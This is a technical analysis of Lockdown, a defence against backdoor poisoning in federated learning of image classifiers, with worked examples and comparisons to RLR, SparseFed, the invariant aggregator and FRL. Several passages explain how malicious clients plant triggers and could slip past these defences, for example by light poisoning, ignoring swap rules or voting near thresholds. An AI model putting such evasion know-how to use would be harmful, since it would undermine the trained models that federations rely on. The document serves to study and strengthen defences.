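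Lockdown doesn't isolate clients from one another at the start of training. Huang and colleagues tested what happens if all clients keep sharing one mask. With IID data, the attack success rate was 49.4%, compared with 66.1% under FedAvg. With non-IID data, it was 85.3%, compared with 86.4%. A smaller shared space gives little protection by itself, and the defence depends on the clients' masks becoming different during training.

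It might seem better to give each client a separate random mask from the beginning. Huang and colleagues report that this increases protection in some cases, and they use it as a repair against one attack designed to beat Lockdown. But it also gives a group of attackers more of the model to work with. They don't calculate how much more, but it follows from the density. If each mask has a density of 0.25, the chance that a given parameter is missing from all four attackers' masks is $0.75^4$, or about 32%. Between them, the attackers can write to the rest:

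$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$$

So four colluding attackers with separate masks start with access to 68% of the parameters, compared with 25% if everyone shares one mask. With the ERK densities in the earlier table, the 68% drops to about 63%, because the attackers' masks overlap more in the small layers.

Separate random masks also give attackers very few parameters to themselves. A typical parameter would be in about ten of the forty masks, nine of them honest clients'. Far fewer than one parameter in a thousand would be in an attacker's mask but no honest client's. So even here, the server couldn't find the backdoor by looking for parameters that only attackers hold, unless the masks changed during training in response to clients' data.

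Separate masks also cause a problem at the final deletion, where Lockdown by default keeps only parameters that appear in at least twenty of the forty final masks. In a layer with a density of 0.25, only about one parameter in 1,700 would appear in that many independent random masks. If the masks started this way and barely changed, the server would delete almost the whole layer. A shared starting mask avoids this because each of its parameters starts in all forty clients' masks and is deleted only if more than half of the clients drop it. With separate masks, either the masks must change much faster, so that honest clients can converge on the same useful parameters, or the threshold must be lower.

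The FedSpa experiments give some evidence on how the choice affects accuracy. When Huang and colleagues gave all clients one fixed mask, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with IID data was 54.6%, close to FedAvg's 55.7%. Fixed but separate masks drastically reduced accuracy with IID data and significantly improved it with non-IID data. When the masks could change during training, starting from separate ones helped slightly in the IID setting and the milder of the two non-IID settings. But these figures measure the accuracy of each client's own masked model on that client's data. Lockdown needs a single model that works for everyone, so it might not gain the same improvement from letting clients specialise.

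### Where masked training came from

Lockdown takes most of its machinery from *sparse training*, which trains a network with most of its connections missing in order to save memory and computation. Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, started from a random network and let the connections change as it learned. Their method, sparse evolutionary training (SET), links each neuron to each neuron in the layer below with probability

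$$p = \frac{\varepsilon\,(n_l + n_{l-1})}{n_l\, n_{l-1}}$$

where $n_l$ and $n_{l-1}$ are the sizes of the two layers and $\varepsilon$ controls the overall density. Mathematicians call a network with independent random links an Erdős–Rényi graph, which gave ERK the first part of its name. After each pass through the data, SET removes the weights closest to zero, 30% of the total in their experiments, and adds the same number of new connections at random. On CIFAR-10, a network of fully connected layers trained this way reached 74.8% accuracy with about 0.3 million weights. An earlier network of the same general type had needed 31 million parameters to reach 74.1%.

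Evci and colleagues improved on SET with RigL, which adds the connections with the largest gradients instead of choosing them at random. They also extended the density formula to convolutional layers, producing ERK. On ImageNet, with 80% of the weights switched off and a uniform density across layers, a fixed random mask reached 70.6% accuracy, SET 72.9% and RigL 74.6%. The full network reached 76.8%. Like RigL, Lockdown starts with a random mask, uses ERK, removes connections by size and restores them by gradient.

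A network can learn well with a random three quarters of its weights missing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* reports that a randomly thinned network trained from scratch can match the full one, and that the size of the network is a key factor. Gadhikar and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, proving that a randomly masked network can approximate any given target network if it is wider than the target by a factor of roughly $1/\log(1/\text{sparsity})$. The factor is about 2.4 times larger with 75% of the weights switched off than with 50%, and about 6.6 times larger with 90% off. This is consistent with Lockdown's tests, where accuracy fell only slightly until masking became heavy, although the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

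Bibikar and colleagues describe FedDST as the first use of changing masks in federated learning. In FedDST, the server sends the same mask to every client. Clients adjust it on some rounds, and the server combines the results into one mask again, so differences between clients never last long. FedSpa, which appeared a month later, let each client keep its own mask. Lockdown closely follows FedSpa, which already had the common random seed, the masked model, the masked gradients and an average that divides by every participating client. But FedSpa used different masks to fit each client's model to that client's data, while Lockdown treats the differences as evidence of which parameters only a few clients need. Lockdown tentatively claims to be the first work to connect sparse training with backdoor defence in federated learning.

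More recent work on efficiency suggests there is less need to change masks during training. *SSFL* (Ohib et al.) has clients score the parameters on their own data before training, combines the scores into a single mask and keeps it fixed. This reduces communication but wouldn't serve Lockdown's purpose, because comparing identical masks would give the server no information.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *FedFit* that methods with changing masks often do little better than a fixed one. With 30% of ResNet-18's parameters active, a fixed mask reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while five earlier methods with changing masks reached 74.0% to 75.1%. The researchers argue that removing small weights and adding parameters with large gradients makes sense for a nearly finished model but is unreliable early in training, especially when clients' data differ. Their own method, which also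 estimates how sharply the error curves around each parameter, reached 76.4%. It still uses ERK to set layer densities.

Lockdown relies on the two criteria that Bi and colleagues criticise. The criteria must lead honest clients to choose similar parameters and malicious clients to choose different ones, even if they don't improve accuracy. If the choices are mostly noise, honest clients' choices will differ from one another almost as much as from the attacker's.

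Some evidence suggests that masks can reflect the data even with cruder rules. When Mocanu and colleagues used SET to train a network on images of handwritten digits, the connections began at random and gradually gathered on the informative pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits are, leaving few or none around the edges. This happened even though SET only removes small weights and adds random ones. Lockdown needs a similar process to pick out a much smaller difference, between clients whose images sometimes contain a trigger and clients whose images never do.

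## How honest and malicious clients' parameters drift apart

Lockdown's clients all start with the same mask, but each client changes its own slightly in every round, so the masks diverge. The client drops the parameters it seems to need least and adds the same number from outside the mask. Huang and colleagues call these steps *subspace pruning* and *subspace recovery*.

### Dropping and adding parameters

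Pruning comes at the end of a round. After its $K$ training steps, the client ranks the weights in its mask by absolute value and drops the smallest ones in each layer:

$$m_{i,t+1} = m_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}} - \text{BottomK}_{\alpha_t}\left(|w_{i,t,K}|\right)$$

Here $m_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}}$ is the mask the client used during the round, BottomK marks each parameter to drop with a one, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the layer to drop in round $t$. Removing a weight close to zero barely changes the network's output.

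Recovery comes at the start of the next round. Parameters outside the mask are all zero in the client's copy, so their size is no guide to which would be useful. The client instead makes one pass over its own data and computes the gradient for every parameter, including those it isn't allowed to train. In each layer, it adds the parameters with the largest gradients, where a change would affect the error most:

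$$m_{i,t+\frac{1}{2}} = m_{i,t} + \text{TopK}_{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(|\nabla f_i(w_{i,t,0})|\right)$$

The formula uses the previous round's rate, $\alpha_{t-1}$, so that the client adds as many parameters as it has just dropped. A dropped parameter can return immediately if its gradient is large enough. In a layer where the ERK rule keeps every parameter, the dropped parameters are the only candidates, so they always return.

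The swap rate falls over the $T$ rounds of training along a cosine curve:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

With Lockdown's defaults, $\alpha_0$ = 0.0001 and $T$ = 200, the rate is half its starting value at round 100 and about a seventh of it at round 150. The cosine schedule comes from RigL, where Evci and colleagues chose it because it did slightly better than the other curves they tried. Since the rate falls slowly at first, nearly half of all swaps happen in the first 50 rounds and just over 80% in the first 100. Clients therefore choose most of their swaps early in training, when Bi and colleagues consider these two criteria least reliable.

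### How poisoned images change the choice

A malicious client's images with the yellow plus sign are labeled "horse", so its network also has to learn to connect the plus sign to the "horse" output. Weights that could help build this connection have large gradients on the poisoned images but small gradients on an honest client's images, unless they are also useful for ordinary classification.

The client computes a single gradient over all its data. If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, the gradient for parameter $j$ is a weighted average:

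$$g_j = (1-p)\, g_j^{\text{clean}} + p\, g_j^{\text{poisoned}}$$

Consider again the five clients and eight parameters, with a starting mask that covers parameters 1 to 4. The earlier example simply supposed that the malicious client took up parameter 7, but now the gradients decide. Suppose parameter 4 ends the round closest to zero for all five clients, so they all drop it, and its gradient is too small to bring it back. The other candidates have these invented gradients:

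| Parameter | Clean images | Poisoned images | Malicious client, half its data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The four honest clients add parameter 5, so their masks become 1, 2, 3 and 5. The malicious client adds parameter 8, so its mask becomes 1, 2, 3 and 8. Only the malicious client's mask now contains parameter 8, but that client still trains parameters 1 to 3 on poisoned images, and all five masks still contain those parameters.

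Huang and colleagues illustrate this separation with a small network trained on handwritten digits. They took the shared model's first-layer weights, kept only those in one client's mask, and drew them as an image. The plus sign was clearly visible when they used an attacker's mask but disappeared when they used an honest client's.

Digits are probably the easiest case, though. In a fully connected network like this one, each first-layer weight connects to a single pixel, and its gradient is the pixel's value times an error signal. If a pixel is black in every honest image and the data represent black as zero, the gradient is zero, so an honest client has no reason to add that weight. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-9, each filter slides over the whole image, so none of its weights is specific to the trigger's location. A filter that responds to the plus sign may well respond to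 the edges of planes and ships too.

The separation also depends on the malicious client following the swap rules. An attacker who controls its own training could simply refuse.

### How far a mask can move

The default swap rate is so low that it tightly limits how different the masks can become. Huang and colleagues don't calculate the limit, but it follows from the schedule. Adding up the rates over 200 rounds gives

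$$\sum_{t=0}^{199} \alpha_t = \frac{0.0001}{2}\left(200 + \sum_{t=0}^{199} \cos\frac{\pi t}{200}\right) = \frac{0.0001}{2} \times 201 \approx 0.01$$

because the cosines cancel in pairs, except for the first, which is 1. Over the whole of training, then, a client can swap at most about 1% of a layer's parameters. With a density of 0.25, this is 4% of its mask in that layer. Even if two clients never made the same choice, at least 92% of each one's final mask would also be in the other's. The real overlap is probably higher, since clients will make some of the same choices and reverse some of their own.

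The limit varies with density. In the two largest layers of the standard ResNet-9, where the ERK formula gives a density of about 18%, the limit is 5.6% of the mask. In each of these layers, a client starts by swapping 236 of about 425,000 parameters per round.

This calculation follows the paper's pseudocode, which multiplies the swap rate by the number of all parameters in the layer, whereas RigL uses only the number of active ones. If Lockdown's released code uses RigL's count, a client can change only 1% of its mask, and any two clients' masks overlap by at least 98%. Clients keep most of their shared starting mask in common under either count, but anyone reproducing the defence should check which one the code uses.

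RigL replaces connections much faster. By default, it starts by replacing 30% of the active connections every 100 training steps. Evci and colleagues kept replacing connections for 25,000 steps in their ImageNet experiments, for a total of about 37 replacements per active connection, about a thousand times Lockdown's total.

Pruning this slowly reveals little about which parameters a client needs. In those two largest layers, it initially removes only the one weight in 1,800 that is closest to zero. A useless weight that starts far from zero will mostly stay there, because Lockdown's weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would reduce an otherwise untouched weight by only about 8% over the roughly 8,000 steps a client takes. Honest clients therefore keep most of the starting mask whether they need it or not, including any of its parameters that an attacker has altered.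 Any difference between attackers' and honest clients' masks must come mainly from the parameters they add.

### Why so little movement seems to be enough

Huang and colleagues tested six starting rates on CIFAR-10 with four BadNet attackers. The second column below shows the results of the calculation above for a layer with a density of 0.25, including repeated swaps of the same parameter.

| Starting rate $\alpha_0$ | Most a client can swap, relative to its mask | IID benign accuracy (%) | IID ASR (%) | Non-IID benign accuracy (%) | Non-IID ASR (%) |
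|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 90.5 | 49.4 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.4% | 90.5 | 5.2 | 87.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.0001 (default) | 4% | 90.1 | 7.1 | 86.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 40% | 88.1 | 3.7 | 84.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 4 times over | 87.2 | 3.5 | 83.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 40 times over | 87.0 | 3.1 | 83.7 | 5.2 |

From the first row to the second, where each client can replace at most one parameter in 250, ASR on non-IID data falls surprisingly far, from 85.3% to 8.5%. Making the swaps ten thousand times faster after that has no clear effect on ASR but lowers benign accuracy by about 3.5 points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a lack of consensus among clients.

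It isn't obvious why changing 0.4% of a mask matters so much when the attackers keep training the other 99.6% on poisoned images. Perhaps an attacker's copy of the model learns the trigger through the few well-chosen parameters added for the attacker alone. Its error on poisoned images would then fall, leaving little gradient to train the backdoor into the shared parameters. Alternatively, the backdoor may spread over both kinds of parameter but fail when the server deletes a few links it depends on. The code may also swap more parameters than the paper's description implies.

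Huang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring how much the final masks overlap would help, as would measuring ASR after the server deletes only the parameters that attackers added.

The absolute number of swaps probably doesn't determine whether Lockdown works. At the lowest working rate in the table, a ResNet-9 client makes about 66 swaps per round. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues found in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* that Lockdown left ASR at 69.5% on a network with 536,768 weights, where a client would make about 54 swaps per round at the default rate. The defence failed there despite nearly as many swaps in a network a twelfth of the size.

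Huang and colleagues also tested whether the gradients matter by having clients add parameters at random instead. This raised ASR from 1.4% to 13.0% with IID data and from 2.2% to 17.2% with non-IID data. They take this as support for using gradients, but with no swapping at all, ASR was 49.4% with IID data and 85.3% with non-IID data. Random additions, which can't reflect anyone's data, therefore already provided most of the protection. The explanation that poisoned images steer the attacker's mask towards backdoor parameters accounts for only the rest.

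With IID data, even that remainder is uncertain. The 1.4% comes from a run that apparently used the default settings, but the main tests gave 7.1% for the same defence. If two such runs can differ by almost six points, the true benefit of gradients could be about half the measured benefit. The non-IID result is more certain, because the 3.4% in the main tests is still far below 17.2%.

Gradients seem to help by leading attackers to the parameters that are most useful for the backdoor. More of the backdoor then ends up in parameters that honest clients don't hold, where the server can delete it. Huang and colleagues say gradients help by making the clients' masks more different from one another, but that can't be the whole explanation, because random choices would make the masks differ more. If two clients each add 1% of a layer at random from the 75% outside the starting mask, they will share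 only about 1.3% of their additions. Honest clients with similar data should agree far more often than that when they choose by gradient.

The same explanation would also explain why choosing parameters by gradient instead of at random lowered benign accuracy by 0.4 points with IID data and 4.0 points with non-IID data. Honest clients with unusual data also add parameters that matter to them and to few others, and accuracy falls when the server deletes those. Parameters added at random matter less to everyone, so deleting them lowers accuracy less.

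### Heavy and light poisoning

In the five-client example, the malicious client adds parameter 8 because half of its data is poisoned. If only 5% were poisoned, its gradient would be about 0.29 for parameter 5 and 0.05 for parameter 8. It would then add parameter 5, as the honest clients do, and its mask would be identical to theirs. With these numbers, the malicious client adds parameter 8 only if more than a third of its data is poisoned. Below that threshold, it trains the backdoor more weakly, but only in parameters that honest clients also hold.

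Huang and colleagues report a pattern of this kind. They varied the share of each attacker's data that was poisoned, with these results for ASR:

| Share poisoned | IID, FedAvg (%) | IID, Lockdown (%) | Non-IID, FedAvg (%) | Non-IID, Lockdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.4 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 19.9 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 66.1 | 7.1 | 86.4 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 94.8 | 4.0 | 96.7 | 3.3 |

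In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues highlight as a separate result that the defence works better at larger poisoning shares. They explain in the paper that heavier poisoning makes the malicious clients' masks deviate further from the honest ones, so the final deletion removes more of the backdoor.

The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The trend appears only with non-IID data and depends on one figure, the 7.6% at the lightest poisoning. From 20% upwards, the non-IID results are flat. The IID results go up and down, with the highest ASR at 50%. Two apparently identical runs differ by six points, so the difference between 7.6% and 3.3% could be chance.

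Lockdown does look weaker against light poisoning when measured by the relative drop in attack success rate (ASR) from undefended FedAvg. With non-IID data, that drop was 97% at the heaviest poisoning and 56% at the lightest. But a lightly poisoned attack that succeeds 7.6% of the time isn't much of a threat.

*FedGraph* (2026), a different kind of defence, offers some support for the general pattern. It filters clients' updates during federated fine-tuning of language models by looking for groups of suspiciously similar updates. Heavier poisoning raised average ASR under FedAvg from 38.3% to 74.8%, but the filter also caught a larger share of the malicious clients.

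The pattern doesn't extend to every way of cleaning a model after training. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences in centralised training, suggests that heavier poisoning probably spreads the backdoor over more neurons and so makes it harder to prune without losing accuracy. But further training on clean data could greatly weaken the backdoor when the poisoning was heavy enough. Heavy poisoning makes a malicious client stand out, which helps only defences that compare clients.

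Light poisoning can still produce a strong attack, which makes it a bigger concern. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who put the trigger on a small number of images from one class, equal to 1.25% of the clean data. A fifth of the clients were malicious. For CIFAR-10 with IID data, they found ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and local training passes at which the undefended model was at least 80% accurate and the attack success rate (ASR) was between 85.6% and 96.5%. None of the seven existing defences they tried worked across all ten.

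Syros and colleagues didn't test Lockdown, but their results suggest that Huang and colleagues' tests of it may have been too easy in this respect. With batches of 64 images, Syros and colleagues found that the backdoor took hold only at very low learning rates, such as 0.01. Lockdown's tests used the same batch size but a learning rate of 0.1. One of the ten dangerous combinations matches those tests in batch size and in using two local passes, but has a learning rate of 0.01. Its attack success rate was 93.9%.

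An attack like this might be much harder for Lockdown to defend against than any in its poisoning tests. With so few poisoned images, the gradients that determine the swaps would come almost entirely from clean data, so the poisoning would do little to make the attackers' masks differ from honest ones. Random differences between masks might still give some protection, as they did when clients added parameters at random. Running Lockdown on the ten combinations would show how much protection they give.

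### Honest clients with unusual data

Honest clients' masks can drift from the majority's for the same reason as an attacker's. Suppose the fifth client in the example is honest but holds nearly all the photographs of ships, and parameter 6 is especially useful for recognising them. It would swap parameter 4 for parameter 6 while the other four clients took parameter 5. The server would receive one mask with an unusual parameter, just as it did with the attacker. A mask shows which parameters a client selected but not why, so the server can't distinguish a rare class of image from a trigger.

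Differences between clients' data hamper sparse training even without an attacker. Guastella, Sani and colleagues (2025) note in *SparsyFed* that these differences make it harder for clients to reach consensus on a sparse model than on a full one, so training takes longer. In Lockdown, the disagreement also lowers accuracy, because the method deletes the parameters on which clients fail to agree. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Lockdown's benign accuracy was 0.7 points below FedAvg's with IID data. The gap grew to 1.2 points at $\alpha$ = 0.8, 2.7 at $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 3.7 at $\alpha$ = 0.2, the most uneven split.

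An unusual honest client may even be more isolated than an attacker. *FedGraph* found that malicious clients tended to send very similar updates because they shared a goal, while honest clients' updates varied more. If masks behave the same way, four attackers with the same trigger would tend to add the same parameters, so each of those parameters would be in four masks, while the parameters that only the ship client needs would be in one.

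These losses may fall mainly on clients with unusual data, and an average over the whole test set would largely hide them. CIFAR-10's ten classes have equal numbers of test images, so if accuracy on ships fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only two. Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, so their results can't rule this out.

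## Deleting the parameters that few clients kept

When training ends, the shared model still contains whatever the malicious clients have written into it. Lockdown's last step, *consensus fusion*, treats each client's final mask as a set of votes. The server counts how many clients hold each parameter and sets to zero every parameter with fewer than $\theta$ votes:

$$[T_\theta(m_{1,T}, \dots, m_{M,T})]_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{M} [m_{i,T}]_j \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

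Here $[m_{i,T}]_j$ is client $i$'s final mask entry for parameter $j$. The server multiplies the trained model by this new mask and deploys the result. By default $\theta$ is 20, half of the 40 clients.

In the five-client example, the four honest clients finished with parameters 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the malicious client with 1, 2, 3 and 8. With a threshold of three votes, the server keeps parameters 1, 2 and 3, which have five votes each, and parameter 5, which has four. It sets parameter 8, which has one vote, to zero, along with parameters 4, 6 and 7, which have none. The malicious client loses the parameter it relied on most for the trigger. However, fusion doesn't change the values of the parameters it keeps, so anything the malicious client trained into 1, 2 and 3 is still in the model.

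### Clearing out untrained parameters

Besides removing backdoors, fusion deletes parameters that were never trained, such as parameters 6 and 7. Both still have their random starting values, although the clients always ran the network with zeros in their place. Around three quarters of the real model's parameters are like this, and deploying the model with their random values would give a network that nobody had trained or tested.

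This makes it hard to interpret the main test of fusion. Huang and colleagues compared the model before and after fusion and found that it raised benign accuracy by up to 60% and cut ASR by up to 80%. Most of the rise in accuracy must come from removing the random values. Some of the fall in ASR may too, because a network that misclassifies most clean images may also label many of them "horse". A threshold of one would be a better baseline, since it deletes the untrained parameters and keeps every parameter in any client's final mask.

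Their test of different thresholds is more informative. A low threshold led to higher ASR and lower benign accuracy, while a very high one severely reduced accuracy and lowered ASR only slightly. They conclude that the best threshold depends on the number of attackers, which the server usually doesn't know, and recommend a threshold of half the clients in general.

### How many honest clients have to agree

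Fusion needs honest clients to agree on most parameters and to leave out the ones the backdoor depends on. Honest clients must also be more than a bare majority, because attackers vote too. If four attackers all hold a parameter, it needs only 16 honest votes to reach 20 votes. With 16 attackers, the most that Huang and colleagues tested, it needs only four honest votes.

Suppose each of the 36 honest clients holds a certain parameter with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The chance that at least 20 of them hold it is about 4%, so fusion will nearly always delete it. If the four attackers also hold it, its chance of surviving rises to 35%. Attackers therefore have the best chance of keeping parameters that roughly half of the honest clients hold.

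Raising the threshold reduces this advantage, but a threshold above 36 would let the attackers delete any parameter by leaving it out of their masks.

Fusion also can't remove a backdoor from any layer that every client holds whole, which probably includes the first two convolutions and the classifier.

### Isolation works against agreement

The more the clients' masks differ, the fewer parameters win enough votes to survive. At the extreme, with forty independent masks of density 0.25, the chance that a parameter reaches 20 votes is the one in 1,700 mentioned earlier:

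$$\sum_{k=20}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.25^k\, 0.75^{40-k} \approx 0.0006$$

Fusion would keep roughly 4,000 of the 6.57 million parameters, and the model would be useless.

Lowering the threshold to ten would keep far more of the model, but it would favour the attackers. A parameter that all four attackers hold would need six honest votes and would survive 92% of the time, while one that none of them holds would need ten and would survive 41% of the time. Independent masks give good isolation, but with them the server can learn almost nothing from the votes about which parameters honest clients need.

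Lockdown's default settings are near the opposite extreme, because each client can replace only about 4% of the shared starting mask. Fusion deletes a starting parameter only if 21 clients drop it, so even if all 40 clients coordinated to delete as much as possible, they could remove only about 8% of the mask (40 × 4% / 21). At least 92% of it survives, including any changes the attackers made to it. Apart from the untrained parameters, fusion mostly deletes the small number that too few clients added.

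The final model's reported size is consistent with this. Huang and colleagues give it as 1.643 million parameters, a quarter of the original. If they counted the parameters instead of multiplying the original size by the density, the clients still agreed at the end on nearly all the parameters to keep.

### What honest clients lose

When the example includes the honest ship client, parameter 6 has only one vote, so fusion deletes it, as it did parameter 8. Lowering the threshold wouldn't reliably help, because a threshold low enough to keep the ship client's parameter would also keep any parameter that several attackers share.

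Huang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this reduces accuracy. On non-IID data, benign accuracy was 88.8% with FedAvg, 88.5% when all clients kept the same fixed mask, and 86.1% with the default swapping, which let the masks diverge. Masking alone therefore lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and divergence lowered it by another 2.4. With IID data, divergence lowered it by only 0.4 points. Some of the loss from divergence may arise during training, when clients train slightly different networks, but disagreement between honest clients still accounts for most of the total loss on non-IID data.

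### The evidence from filter 86

Filter 86, discussed earlier, is the clearest example of fusion. Its large weights were in an attacker's mask but not in an honest client's. Huang and colleagues also show the layer's weights after fusion, and they present the filter as an example of poisoned parameters that fusion can remove.

The swap limits allow this. In the standard ResNet-9, a filter in that layer has 4,608 weights, of which about 830 would be in the shared starting mask. An attacker could add all the rest with about a sixth of the swaps it can make in the layer. But fusion would keep the shared weights, with whatever the attacker had trained into them. Setting only this filter's added weights to zero and measuring ASR again would show how much of the backdoor depended on those added weights.

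In the small network trained on handwritten digits, the plus sign visible through an attacker's mask was also gone after fusion, though that network is probably an unusually easy case.

### Voting on the direction of each change

Lockdown holds one vote, at the end, on which parameters to keep. Other defences also decide parameter by parameter but judge the clients' changes in every round. Robust learning rate (RLR), which Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, proposed, counts how many clients raise a parameter and how many lower it. The server then sets its learning rate for parameter $j$ to

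$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \text{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_{k,j}$ is client $k$'s change to the parameter and sgn is +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. With forty clients and a threshold of 8, the setting for CIFAR-10, at least 24 clients have to agree on a direction. If they don't, the server applies the average change in reverse. The reasoning is that malicious and honest updates will point in different directions on at least some parameters, and that the reversal moves the model away from the attackers' goal there.

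On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, RLR cut ASR from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by only half a point. It can also remove a backdoor that is already in the model. Ozdayi and colleagues switched it on at round 41, when ASR was 100%, and by round 124 ASR had fallen to 0%. On non-IID handwritten digits, the result was sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 7, ASR fell from 99% to 2% and then climbed back to 45%, while with a threshold of 8 it ended at 1.4%.

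RLR has the same conflict between protection and agreement as Lockdown. As the share of attackers in the Fashion-MNIST test rose to 40%, Ozdayi and colleagues raised the threshold to 20, which required 30 of the 40 clients to agree. ASR stayed at 0%, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.5%. Attackers who only wanted to ruin the model could do far more damage at that setting. If all 16 voted against 24 unanimous honest clients, their votes would sum to only 8, and the server would reverse every step of honest training.

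A smaller group can exploit two weaknesses. First, when a parameter barely matters to honest clients, their votes are close to coin flips, so four attackers who vote together would get their direction past the threshold of 8 about 31% of the time. Second, the vote ignores the size of each change. If 36 honest clients raise a parameter by 0.01 and four attackers lower it by 1, the vote passes easily, but the average change is −0.091, in the attackers' direction. To prevent this, RLR needs a limit on the size of updates, and Ozdayi and colleagues note that it can be combined with clipping.

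### Keeping only the largest changes

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) selects which parameters to change without a vote. The server clips each client's update to a maximum size, averages the updates and adds the changes left over from earlier rounds. It then changes only the $k$ parameters with the largest totals and stores the remaining changes for the next round. In tests on a ResNet-9, the smallest $k$ was 1,000, or about 0.015% of the model's parameters.

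The idea is that attackers push in different directions from most honest clients, so the parameters they need will rarely be among the largest. Clipping is essential because without it, an attacker can enlarge its update until it fills all $k$ places. In Panda and colleagues' tests, such an attacker succeeded completely.

SparseFed is designed for large fleets of phones, where each device may take part only once. Lockdown's vote would reveal little there, because a client would have only one round to change its mask. In a simulation with 2% of devices malicious, the attackers tried to change the model's answers on 500 chosen CIFAR-10 images. They succeeded on 4.6% of the images under SparseFed and 100% under clipping alone. An attacker who knew in advance which $k$ parameters the server would update did only slightly better than one who didn't.

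The paper says that SparseFed lowers accuracy by no more than 1%, but in its results without attackers, accuracy fell from 90.0% with no defence to 87.0% with $k$ = 50,000 and 79.8% with $k$ = 1,000.

SparseFed's stored changes could also help a patient attacker, because a change that misses the top $k$ is saved for later rounds. If honest clients don't consistently push a parameter in one direction, their changes to it will tend to cancel out over time, while the attackers' small changes add up until the parameter enters the top $k$.

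### Requiring agreement and discarding extremes

The invariant aggregator combines a vote on the direction of updates with a limit on their size. In *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) observe that honest gradients are tiny for many parameters in a well-trained network. Random noise then determines which way honest clients move those parameters, and attackers can outweigh them with small updates.

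In each round, the server first computes an *AND-mask*, which keeps a parameter only if clients agree sufficiently on its direction:

$$m_j = 1 \text{ if } \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sgn}(g_{i,j})\right| \ge \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $g_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s update to parameter $j$, and $N$ is the number of clients in the round. If agreement on a parameter is too low, the server leaves it unchanged for that round. Otherwise, the server takes a trimmed mean, which discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest.

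Wang and colleagues argue that leaving the parameter alone is safer than reversing its update, as RLR does. Suppose an attacker tries to lower a parameter by 0.1, but the average update is still +0.5. If agreement is low, RLR changes the update to −0.5, which lowers the parameter further than the attacker could have alone.

The trimmed mean removes the large changes that let the attackers outweigh the honest clients under RLR. If the server discards a quarter of the forty values at each end, all four changes of −1 disappear and the average is +0.01. The four attackers can still decide a close vote. At a $\tau$ of 0.2, 24 of the forty clients must agree, as under RLR, so the attackers would succeed just as often on coin-flip parameters. But if their changes are large, trimming removes them, and the parameter moves only about as far as a typical honest client would move it.

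Wang and colleagues tested these rules on CIFAR-10 against an *edge-case* attack, which uses unusual images that honest clients are unlikely to have. Attackers controlled 20% of the clients.

| Rule | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| SparseFed | 66.2 | 98.4 |
| RLR | 65.9 | 45.0 |
| AND-mask alone | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7 | 51.2 |
| AND-mask with trimmed mean | 67.7 | 0.1 |

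Neither half of the method did much alone, but together they nearly eliminated the attack. SparseFed did worse than no defence, as one would expect if postponed changes add up on parameters that honest clients rarely update. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that malicious updates, like honest ones, can produce large totals.

In another test, attackers scaled up the parts of their updates that passed the AND-mask, and ASR reached only 1.3%. When they also sent identical updates, ASR was 4.9%.

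The method was less effective on tweet sentiment classification, where ASR was 29.6%, compared with 44.0% under FedAvg and 9.5% with no attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that clients share fewer useful patterns in this kind of text than in images, so there is less for them to agree on. The CIFAR-10 experiment also did not meet an assumption of the theoretical guarantee, that $\tau = 1 - 2\alpha$. With the experiment's $\alpha$ of 0.25, $\tau$ should have been 0.5, but it was set to 0.2.

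### Ranking connections instead of changing weights

Federated rank learning prevents clients from writing weight values. In *FRL* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), the server creates a network with random weights that never change. Each client uses its own data to rank the connections in each layer from least to most useful. In every round, the server adds up the ranks to produce a new shared ranking, and the final model keeps the top half of the connections. This works because a large random network contains smaller networks that perform well without any weight training.

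A client can't exaggerate a ranking the way it can scale an update. Suppose a layer has four connections, A to D, and four honest clients each give them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A malicious client reverses these scores. The totals are 17, 14, 11 and 8, so the server still keeps A and B. But if two of the honest clients prefer C to B, then B and C each get 10 points from the honest clients, and the malicious client decides which one stays. As with Lockdown's threshold, a minority has the most influence near the cut-off.

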